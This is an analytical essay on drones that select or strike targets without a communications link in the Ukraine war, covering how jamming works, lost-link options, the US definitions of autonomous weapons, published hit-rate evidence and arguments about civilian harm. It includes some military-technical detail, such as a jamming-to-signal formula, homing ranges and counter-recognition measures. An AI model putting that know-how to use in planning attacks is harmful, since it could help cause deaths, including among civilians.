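# Weapons that choose targets without a communications link: are the gains worth the costs?

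## What is a weapon that fights without a radio link?

With most armed drones, an operator some kilometres away steers the drone and watches its camera feed over a link that runs by radio, satellite or cable. A few weapons can select and strike a target with no working link to anybody, an ability called communication-independent autonomy. Interest in them has grown quickly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because both armies there defend themselves by disrupting the link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* put the number of jammers along the front lines in the tens of thousands. Arms makers have responded by building drones that do parts of the operator's work themselves, and the argument is mostly about one of those parts, choosing what to hit.

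### How jamming cuts the link

The radio link has an uplink, which carries the operator's commands to the drone, and a downlink, which brings live video back. The drones that dominate the war in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot flies by watching video from the nose camera. According to Electronics360, they usually use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz radio bands. An operator who loses the uplink can still watch but can't steer, and one who loses the downlink has to steer without seeing. In either case, a drone with no autonomy crashes or hovers until its battery runs out.

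Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot read it. People often picture the jammer silencing the transmitter, but as Cogecog's *How does radio jamming work?* points out, it acts on the receiver. What counts is how strong the noise is there compared with the real signal, a quantity that Sentrycs' *RF Jamming*, a glossary entry from a counter-drone company, calls the jamming-to-signal ratio. Radio power falls with the square of distance in open air, so for the uplink, with similar antennas on both sides,

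J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. Take a target ten kilometres from the operator, with a jammer of equal power parked beside it. Halfway there the ratio is 1. With one kilometre to go it is 81, with 500 metres to go 361, and with 100 metres to go about 9,800. Real receivers put up with some noise, for instance by hopping between frequencies, and a stronger transmitter pushes the point of failure closer to the target. The squared term still catches up with them.

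The same law applies to the downlink, but its receiver is with the operator, so a jammer beside the target has no distance advantage over the drone's transmitter. Terrain causes much of the signal loss instead. Signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, and a drone that dives at something behind a hill or a row of trees drops below the radio horizon, where the ground blocks the signal. The video can break up in the last seconds even without jamming. Jamming and terrain both disrupt the link over the same stretch, which is presumably why the developers of the TFL-1, an add-on for Ukrainian drones, designed it to take over for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

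Jamming usually weakens a link without cutting it completely. A thin link, one that is slow, delayed or intermittent, may still carry short messages when it can no longer carry live video. Both sides also keep changing the firmware and frequencies of their drones to get around jamming, so a jamming method that worked last week might be worthless today, according to Calibre Defence's *The view from a fibre optic FPV*. A related attack, spoofing, sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one. A drone that accepts a false satellite position will fly to the wrong place.

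Drones can avoid radio jamming without autonomy. In Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next level fibre optic drones*, Peter Lee, a professor at the University of Portsmouth, describes attaching a reel of fibre-optic cable to an ordinary FPV drone. The cable carries commands and video out of jammers' reach. This drone fights without a radio link, but a person flies it all the way to impact. The dispute is over weapons that have lost every kind of link or never needed one.

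### What the drone does next

Somebody has to decide before launch what the drone will do when contact ends. Engineers call this lost-link behaviour, and the options are few.

| Lost-link behaviour | What happens | Who chooses a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone flies back towards its launch point | Nobody; there is no attack |
| Circle | It holds over an area and waits for the link to come back | The operator, if contact returns |
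| Land | It comes down where it is | Nobody |
| Self-destruct | It blows up or disables itself | Nobody, though the blast falls wherever the drone happens to be |
| Finish the attack | It continues to a target that the operator picked before the link failed | The operator |
| Search | It looks for an object that fits a stored description and strikes it | The machine |

Returning home and landing are the standard settings on consumer drones, and Sentrycs lists both among the results that jamming often triggers. The last row is the only one in which a machine chooses the target. However, designers can combine the rows in sequence, so a drone ordered to circle for ten minutes and then search will select its own targets after the wait. The stored description, called the target profile, is the sensor pattern that triggers a strike, such as the outline of a tank in a camera image or the pulse of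 a particular radar.

### Navigation, homing and selection

News reports tend to call any drone with a chip on board an "AI drone", whatever the chip does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* and found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* says builders attach a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that handles target recognition and navigation, including the last approach to the target. To see who decides what, it is better to treat the last approach separately from the rest of navigation. A single flight, say against a supply truck ten kilometres away with a jammer near it,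 shows the differences.

Suppose first that the drone has onboard navigation and nothing else. When the link fails at kilometre six, the drone works out its position without radio or satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images, and flies on to the coordinates it received at launch. The operator has chosen a place. If the target is a bridge, it will still be there, and the operator loses only the chance to change the drone's course. A truck may have driven off ten minutes earlier, and the drone would then arrive over an empty lay-by.

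With terminal homing, a weapon steers itself over the last stretch to a target that a person has already picked. The operator finds a truck on the video and marks it, and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture after the link drops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone doing this in a video feed that Russian forces intercepted. Once the link drops, the operator can no longer abort the attack. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take twenty seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the truck. CSIS reported that the distance at which Ukrainian software can recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At the same speed, that extends the time without human control to between forty and eighty seconds.

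A drone with onboard target selection can attack a truck that its operator has never seen. It flies to its assigned area without contact, compares its camera images with a target profile, and dives at a match. The person who launched it has chosen a type of target, an area and perhaps a time limit. Which truck it hits, and what is nearby at the time, depends on what the drone comes across.

Target recognition is hard to classify as either homing or selection. Software that draws a box around a tank and waits for the operator to confirm helps a person choose, but the same software selects targets if it doesn't wait. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as supervised by an operator. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous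 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues from this example that a weapon's status depends on how a military chooses to run it as well as on what it can do. An outsider would therefore learn little about that status by inspecting the hardware.

### Three categories, and a link that does not define them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. These terms follow the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the source of much of the debate's vocabulary.

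Gregory Allen, who then directed an AI governance project at CSIS, stressed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) that the threshold for autonomy concerns only selecting and engaging targets. Flying itself around a mountain does not make a missile more autonomous in this sense. The definitions don't require artificial intelligence either. Allen's example is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old loitering munition, which is an expendable drone that circles an area until it finds a target or runs out of fuel. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy needs only conventional software to circle for up to nine hours, detect emissions that match a library of enemy radars, and dive at the source.

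The link is not part of the definitions either. A fire-and-forget missile may have no contact with anyone after launch and still count as semi-autonomous, because a person chose its target. A ship's defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles by itself is autonomous even if its crew is standing beside it. Jamming can still affect a weapon's category. It gives designers a reason to add onboard target selection to weapons that had none, and it can cut an operator-supervised weapon off from its supervisor. The weapon must then either stop attacking or continue as an autonomous weapon that nobody watches.

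It is uncertain how many weapons already work this way. CSIS concluded in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine and that people still made the decisions to engage. Ukrainian intelligence, however, says the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, selects targets onboard. A 2021 United Nations report raised the same possibility about Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes. According to a claim made public in June 2026, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako traces this claim to one drone developer and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it, so it deserves caution.

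### A hard case: the wrong truck

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons becomes unclear when a drone loses its lock on a target. Suppose an operator marks a truck, jamming cuts the link, and smoke then causes the tracking software to lose the truck. When the smoke thins, the camera finds a truck of the same model, and the drone hits it. This may be the truck the operator marked or a different one.

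If the weapon hit a different truck, no person selected that truck. The operator chose an individual vehicle, and "a truck like that one" does not describe a specific target group, because the Department of Defense excludes a mere type or model from that term. A particular formation of tanks would qualify, but a model of tank would not. If the operator had selected the whole convoy, a hit on either truck would have matched the operator's choice.

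The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to engage, so two weapons can be classified differently even if people on the road could not tell their strikes apart. Suppose a tracker locked on one truck jumps to another. If the engineers meant it to hold the first truck, the weapon is still semi-autonomous and has malfunctioned. If they wrote a routine that looks for the nearest similar vehicle after a lost lock, they have built in an autonomous mode, whatever name they sell it under.

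A designer can limit the problem by letting the drone search for a lost target only briefly and near its last known position. These limits have to be tight, because a truck moving at ten metres a second could be anywhere within 20 metres of that position after two seconds and within 200 metres after twenty, an area a hundred times as large. The software could mistake any vehicle of the same model in that area for the target. Machine selection therefore seems to begin when the software can no longer tell the chosen vehicle from others like it, which may happen within seconds.

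The same difficulty arises at a larger scale. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The US text leaves open whether the drones may then hunt individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Just Security suggests that hunting them would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

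### The dispute

Supporters of onboard target selection argue, including in War on the Rocks, that a weapon that depends on a link to its operator fails where the enemy has most reason to jam, and that armies lack the people to fly every drone by hand. They add that software does not tire or panic and may therefore make fewer mistakes. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* argues that requiring human approval for every interception in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths, including among civilians. Critics reply that nobody can order such a weapon to return, stand down or destroy itself once it is out of contact, that an enemy can fool it with spoofing or decoys, and that nobody can be sure how it will behave in surroundings its makers did not foresee. Mako also worries that a weapon with no link may leave no video or operator logs for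 investigators. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the ICRC repeated this call in November 2026, after states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will bind them.

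## How much effectiveness does onboard autonomy save under jamming?

Supporters of onboard autonomy claim that, under jamming, drones that finish the attack by themselves hit more often than drones that need an operator to the end. An army could check this by counting hits. Nearly all the published figures come from the war in Ukraine, and nearly all concern terminal homing, in which a person has already picked the target. People who want weapons to choose their own targets often cite the same figures, although the figures provide little evidence of how well weapons can do this.

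### From one or two hits in ten to seven or eight

In her 2025 CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do a job that used to take eight or nine. She attributes the gain mainly to "last-mile navigation", her term for terminal homing. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) repeated the figure for drones saved on the day the study came out.

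The figures rest on interviews. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but she gives no count of launches and no comparison of similar units attacking similar targets with and without homing. Some of the interviewees sell homing modules, although CSIS had no direct sponsor for the study. The interviewees' agreement shows that people who know the weapons well commonly accepted the figures, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

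The size of the gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Her summary that homing makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits a starting rate of 20%. Homing would multiply a 10% success rate by seven or eight, and a highly skilled pilot's rate by 1.4 to 2.7. It therefore seems to help soldiers with little training most, and they can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. That is an advantage for an army short of pilots, but it would exist even without jamming.

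It is also unclear which drones the percentages count. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, about a quarter of FPV drones have a technical fault that prevents take-off, and crews often cannot repair it in the field. If that is also true of drones with homing modules, then even with perfect homing, no more than about 75% of the drones a crew unpacks could hit a target. The 70 to 80% is presumably a share of launched drones, or only of drones that got near a target. "Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to strike within what they call a reasonable radius, which for a tank may mean disabling rather than destroying it.

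Finally, few drones had the technology. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. If better units got the first modules, or saved them for better targets, comparing these drones with the average drone would overstate the software's effect.

### Other numbers, and who supplied them

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a homing module for roughly $70, told the Kyiv Independent (*AI drones in Ukraine*) that one brigade had gone from hitting 20% of its targets to 80%. He called these results preliminary. They closely match Bondar's range, but may not be independent of it, because CSIS interviewed Azhnyuk for its study. According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, claims a direct-hit rate above 70% with homing. Bondar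 told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka where a Russian drone team was hiding. Russian jammers had already stopped one pilot's two attempts with ordinary FPV drones. A second pilot, with the call sign Lipa, then locked a Bumblebee drone onto the building and let go of the controls. The drone lost contact on the way down and still hit the wall, though nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said that his crew could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. These accounts are good evidence that homing can save an attack that jamming would have ended, but they don't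 show how often it does, because reporters rarely write about drones that lock onto the wrong object.

The same New York Times reporter heard from technicians in Ukrainian units that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is consistent with the success stories, because software that may well be worse than a good pilot with a clear picture will still beat a pilot who has lost the video feed.

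Official statistics don't show how much effectiveness autonomy saves under jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, announced that drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets since the start of 2026 (*Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones*, 2026). He didn't say how many drones were launched or break the total down by type of guidance, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Units also earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to document hits but not misses.

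### One drone, four hit rates

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, is one of the few products for which several parties have published figures. Its software picks out possible targets, a pilot confirms one, and the drone then flies on by itself. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* gives the lowest figure. The others come from razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*, DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* and Helsing itself.

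| Where | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Combat conditions in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases (36%) | A Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry, which WELT obtained and Militarnyi relayed |
| Training ground in Lithuania, spring 2026, with jamming | 15 of 17 targets (88%) | razomua.media, on an exercise with US and British troops |
| Ukraine's 59th Brigade | About 80% of launched drones | Soldiers in a Ukrainian state media video, which DraftIDF summarised |
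| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | Helsing, quoted by Militarnyi |

The samples are small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. The 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 16 to 61% for five hits in fourteen, and about 66 to 97% for fifteen in seventeen. Something else differed, perhaps the drone version, the weather, the crews or the jamming.

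Several problems could explain the gap between the trial and front-line results. European Pravda's *Media: Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the model lacked some of the AI components meant to enable autonomous control. RBC-Ukraine, also citing Bloomberg, added that jamming near the front had repeatedly broken the drones' contact with their operators. In one set of front-line tests only a quarter of the drones launched, which Bloomberg's sources blamed on the catapult. The results in the Ukrainian document are therefore a poor measure of what homing can do, because they partly reflect a drone without the full software. Still, the front exposed faults that trials abroad had not, so an 88% score on a training ground should not be treated as a combat result.

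Helsing (2026) disputes the criticism, saying that the unit that ran the front-line tests afterwards asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. The company later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). A sergeant in the unit that DW visited said that Helsing's older and simpler HF-1 had also performed badly at first, but had hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk after the manufacturer made changes. The sergeant has no obvious commercial interest in that figure, which is well below those in manufacturers' brochures and well above the 10 to 15% that Bondar's interviewees gave for the ordinary FPV drone.

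### What homing does not repair

Jamming is only one reason why drones miss. War on the Rocks notes that Ukrainian winter nights last about 14 hours, that few FPV drones have night vision, and that models with it cost twice as much as the basic one. Wind, rain, snow and fog can ground them altogether. Homing software adds another weakness in bad weather because it steers by the camera. In a test that the Kyiv Independent watched in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the lens of a small attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. The HX-2 crew that DW accompanied gave up a mission when cloud moved in and the pilot had trouble navigating. On a later flight, in better weather, the crew hit a truck.

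Clutter causes a different problem. The simplest trackers follow a patch of pixels, which changes when a truck drives into the shadow of a tree line. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that recognising the vehicle again was among the biggest improvements in his newer software. Makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour, yet the headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) stated that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Test conditions probably explain part of the disagreement. The New York Times reporter watched a drone with a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics chase a black SUV around farm tracks for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off by turning. But the chase took place in daylight, with a constant clear line of sight and no other vehicles in the picture.

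Better recognition needs better hardware, which is lost when the weapon explodes. Developers told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that more onboard computing adds weight and draws power, leaving less for explosives, sensors and range. The camera matters as much as the chip, because a target that covers only a few pixels is hard to lock onto. Thermal cameras would help at night but are expensive. Most of Ukraine's visual data comes from cheap analogue cameras, according to Bondar, which limits what developers can train the software to recognise.

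Partly for these reasons, manual control is still widespread. Drones under full human control still far outnumbered semi-autonomous ones at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds, according to The New York Times. Some operators also dislike how autonomy changes the controls. WELT's investigation reported that the HX-2's rigid touch control forced crews into risky manoeuvres in flight.

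### How the gain depends on the jamming

A simple model shows why two honest observers can disagree about the value of homing. Let j be the share of attacks in which jamming cuts the link, L the hit rate when the link holds, and A the hit rate when the drone finishes alone on a target that its operator has already marked. Suppose that a jammed drone without homing always misses. Then

hit rate with remote control only = (1 − j) × L

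hit rate with homing added = (1 − j) × L + j × A

Suppose L = 50% and A = 40%, so the software does somewhat worse than a pilot with a working link. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from battlefield data.

| Share of attacks jammed | Remote control only | With homing added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| 10% | 45% | 49% | 4 points |

The software is equally good in both rows, but it more than doubles the number of hits under heavy jamming and raises it by less than a tenth under light jamming. A unit facing a well-equipped Russian brigade and a unit on a quiet stretch of the front could therefore accurately report very different benefits from the same module.

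If a drone costs $500 and the homing module $70, homing also cuts the cost per hit under heavy jamming, from $2,500 to about $1,300. Under light jamming, the cost per hit rises slightly, from about $1,110 to $1,160, because the module adds 14% to the price of each drone but only 9% to the number of hits. An army that expected little jamming might do better to buy more drones without the module, unless it was short of pilots.

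The model also shows that overcoming jamming cannot by itself explain Bondar's figures. If 60% of attacks are jammed and half of the rest hit, reaching 70 to 80% overall would require homing to succeed in 83 to 100% of the jammed attacks, while a pilot with a perfect picture succeeds in only 50%. The software probably also helps when the link is working, by compensating for unskilled flying and for a video delay that CSIS put at two to three seconds. Those are good reasons to install it, but they don't require a weapon that can fight without a link.

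Better radios and better coordination would lower j, the share of attacks that are jammed, and so reduce what homing can add. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone failed in Ukraine partly because it transmitted on static frequencies, and that its successor copes much better. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces acknowledged that Ukrainian forces also jam their own drones by accident.

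Fibre-optic control reduces j further, almost to zero, without removing the operator. In the model, a cable drone that matched the 50% hit rate of an unjammed radio drone would beat homing at any level of jamming. But the cable's reel takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or battery, its length caps the range, and it can snag or snap. With these handicaps, the cable drone would need a hit rate of 44% to match homing under heavy jamming and 49% under light jamming. Cable drones also don't help an army that lacks pilots. Russia has nonetheless produced them in quantity, according to Euromaidan Press. No published trial appears to have tested cable and homing drones against the same targets, which is the comparison a buyer would most want. Until one does, heavy jamming alone is a weak argument for removing the operator, at least within a cable's reach.

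### When the link fails before anyone has picked a target

Homing helps only if the operator marks the target before contact ends. CSIS describes two ways Russia jams drones. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within 200 to 300 metres. Software that can lock on from a kilometre away defeats them, because the operator has chosen the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Larger installations cover much wider areas, where a drone may lose its link long before its camera shows anything worth hitting. It then has nothing to home on, and only a weapon that selects its own target could still attack a moving truck.

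In the same example, jamming cuts the link in 60% of attacks, but now 40% of all attacks lose it after the operator has marked a target and 20% lose it before. Homing raises the hit rate from 20% to 36%. Onboard selection could add at most another eight points if it did as well as homing, bringing the total back to 44%, but only two points if it hit one time in ten. If long-range jamming cuts the link before the mark in 50% of attacks and after it in 10%, homing raises the hit rate only to 24%, and selection as good as homing would add 20 points. The military case for machine selection therefore depends on how often the link is lost before an operator marks a target, and on how well the software finds targets that no person has seen.

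There is hardly any evidence on how well the software performs. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously to Euromaidan Press, said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots spotted. He thought this would improve with time. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told the same outlet that his model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and showed the reporter images of vehicles labelled with percentages. Each percentage is the model's own score for one picture, and does not measure how often the model is right or how many targets it misses. The HX-2 pilot in DW's report said the drone also cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. This is a nuisance when an operator is watching, but a drone hunting alone could hit a wreck and still record a successful strike.

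Reports that such weapons have killed people provide even less evidence about hit rates. Tom's Hardware cited an academic who concluded that the claimed test near Chasiv Yar must have shown humans in the loop to be more effective, but this is an inference, since no comparison with piloted drones has been published. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (August 2026) summarised a New York Times report on a July strike that experts believed was the first in which Russia killed people without a human in the loop. Bondar, who assessed in 2025 that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield, now judges that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. It has become harder to maintain that nobody uses these weapons, but whether they hit more often than the alternatives remains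 unknown.

In most of what officials present as autonomous success, a person still chooses the target. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Fedorov announced an interceptor that automates 95% of the process of shooting down a Russian Shahed attack drone, but he also explained that the operator selects the target and orders the strike. Long-range drones do cross great distances without relying on a link, and CSIS found that onboard navigation is indispensable for passing the belt of jamming, some 60 kilometres wide, along the Russian border. But their targets include refineries, which don't move and which intelligence officers choose days or weeks ahead. The Lyutyi drone reportedly made up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and its final approach was still mainly manual. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that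 Ukraine would soon let such drones choose their own targets, because they fly for so long over cities and civilians.

Operation Spiderweb is the case people most often cite as proof that drones can carry on without a link. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks near several Russian airfields and struck bombers on the ground. The SBU said afterwards that operators and software had shared control, and that some drones that lost their signal had switched to AI and followed a planned route to a designated target. This is plausible, since the drones needed only abilities that Ukrainian companies were already selling. But the claim comes from the service that ran the operation, which had a strong incentive to make its drones look hard to stop. The SBU did not say how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit an aircraft, so the hit rate for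 autonomous flight is unknown.

Even on the SBU's account, it is uncertain what the software did. The drones that lost contact were navigating and homing if planners had assigned each one a particular bomber, but they were selecting targets if the software went for whichever bomber it found. A large aircraft of a known type, parked in the open on a known airfield, is about the easiest target for a recognition program. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Euromaidan Press that Russian forces responded by repainting their aircraft and putting tyres on them, so that a drone comparing its camera image with stored pictures might fail to find a match. The Russian command evidently took machine recognition seriously, but its precautions do not establish that any drone used it that day.

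## Could weapons that choose their own targets harm fewer civilians?

Supporters of machine selection also claim that software would strike the wrong people less often than soldiers do. That would be a reason to use such weapons even where the communications link works. But if the claim is false, every attack that autonomy makes possible despite jamming brings an added risk to civilians. Two texts from before the drone war in Ukraine, one by an American roboticist and one by the US government, set out the supporters' case in detail.

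### Arkin's argument, premise by premise

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin expected robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. Arkin, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, argued from four premises: soldiers regularly harm civilians, by crime or by mistake; fear, anger and stress cause much of that harm; machines can fight without them; and machines will in time tell lawful targets from civilians at least as well as soldiers can. If all this holds, sending machines in place of soldiers saves civilian lives. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he suggested that armies might then even have a moral duty to send them.

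Arkin bases his claim that soldiers often behave badly on a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Mistreatment included hitting or kicking someone and damaging property unnecessarily, so the survey is weak evidence about how often troops kill the wrong person. It also covered ground troops, who meet civilians face to face, but no drone crews.

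The same survey supports the link between emotion and mistreatment of civilians. Angry soldiers, and those who had seen heavy combat, were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as calmer ones. But Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders, poor training and pressure from superiors for a high body count. The officer who writes a weapon's target profile would still feel that pressure, even though the software would not.

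The argument that a machine can hold its fire is strongest when the machine replaces a soldier at a checkpoint. If a car approaches fast, the soldier may die if he waits too long to find out who is in it. A robot can wait, because the army loses only a robot if the car carries a bomb. A remotely piloted drone already has this advantage, since its operator sits kilometres away and would survive the loss of the aircraft. Letting the drone choose its own targets gains nothing here. Remote operators can still be angry, though, and distance may make killing easier. Arkin himself worried about "numbed killing" by crews who never see their victims up close.

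Arkin also hoped to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and scenario fulfilment is thought to be part of the reason. A recognition program would not have been frightened, but it could still make a similar mistake if it had learned only a few categories, because it might put a tractor into whichever one fits best.

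Two more of Arkin's reasons for optimism depend on a working communications link. He expected robots to combine information from many remote sensors faster than a person could, and to watch the soldiers beside them and report any crimes. A drone that has lost every link can't report to anyone, and it has only its own camera and what its makers stored on board.

The argument depends most on the remaining issue, recognition. Arkin lists telling targets apart on the spot, and recognising people who are out of the fight, among "profound technological challenges". He thought that machines could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and his own prototype had run only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Taken as a whole, his argument offers little support for releasing today's target-selecting drones over a populated area.

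### What the US government added

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva expert meetings on autonomous weapons, claims that such technologies could reduce the risk to civilians in five ways. Its examples come from existing weapons and software, and few involve a machine choosing a target.

| Claimed benefit | Example | What the machine chooses |
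|---|---|---|
| Weapons that disarm themselves | Anti-aircraft shells that self-destruct if they miss | No target |
| Better knowledge of where civilians are | Software that searches hours of surveillance video | Which images analysts look at |
| Better forecasts of an attack's effects | Programs that estimate collateral damage in minutes | No target |
| Automated targeting | Guided bombs and missiles; submunitions that look for tanks | Usually the path to a person's target; with the submunitions, the vehicle |
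| Less need to fire in self-defence | Guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells | Which projectile to shoot |

The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer bombs presumably meant less danger to people living nearby. The case shows the value of guidance, but it is not evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because people had chosen the bridge, and it could not move or turn out to be a civilian vehicle.

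Each submunition in the CBU-105 bomb uses sensors to find a tank or armoured vehicle instead of exploding wherever it lands. A commander still has to judge whether the area below contains enemy armour. If it does, a bomb that looks for vehicles is probably safer for civilians than one that scatters explosives without seeking targets.

The United States (2020) later proposed that the Geneva experts catalogue examples under the same five headings. The Cipher Brief's warning about requiring human approval for every interception concerns air defence, where most targets are drones sent to kill people. It does not easily apply to a drone looking for trucks on a road.

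### Fewer civilians than what?

CNA (2018), a report by an American research organisation, argued that governments should judge autonomous weapons by results, and recommended that the Geneva talks turn from process, such as human control, to reducing the number of unintended attacks. The standard is reasonable, but somebody has to decide what to compare the results with. If a truck stands beside a farm and jamming prevents the army from flying an ordinary FPV drone there, a drone that searches for trucks by itself can look good or bad depending on what the army would have done without it.

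If the army would otherwise have shelled the farm with unguided artillery, the drone probably harms fewer people. Shells scatter and kill whoever is near where they land, while a small drone that dives at the outline of a truck puts its explosive in one place. The drone may sometimes pick the farmer's truck, but a barrage might have hit both trucks and the house.

If the army would otherwise have called off the attack, the drone can only add to the harm, at least in the short run, because it exposes people at the farm to an attack that would not have happened. The truck may go on to supply a gun that shells a town, and a commander can fairly count the benefit of preventing that, but it is harder to estimate than the danger to the farm. Air defence is the clear exception, since an attack drone that nobody intercepts will come down on someone.

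Supporters tend to have in mind an operator whose link is failing. The picture freezes, the video runs seconds late, and the operator, in a hurry, may steer into the wrong vehicle. Software with a clear view from the drone's own camera could well do better. But terminal homing already provides that advantage while leaving the choice of target to a person. If the link fails before the operator has seen any truck, the software has no stressed decision to improve on, and the real alternative is again artillery or no attack.

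Today's software probably makes more errors than a careful operator with clear live video, if the Ukrainian technicians who spoke to The New York Times are right about its accuracy. The operator can circle, see who gets out of the truck and ask a second person to look. Within reach of a fibre-optic cable, the operator can do this even under jamming. The case that weapons that choose their own targets would make fewer errors is therefore strongest where the army would otherwise use a cruder weapon, and where neither a cable nor homing would work.

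### What operators with live video did in Ukraine

That comparison assumes a careful operator, but UN investigators have documented how far real operators can fall short of this ideal. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Most of the drones carried cameras that showed the operator the target in real time.

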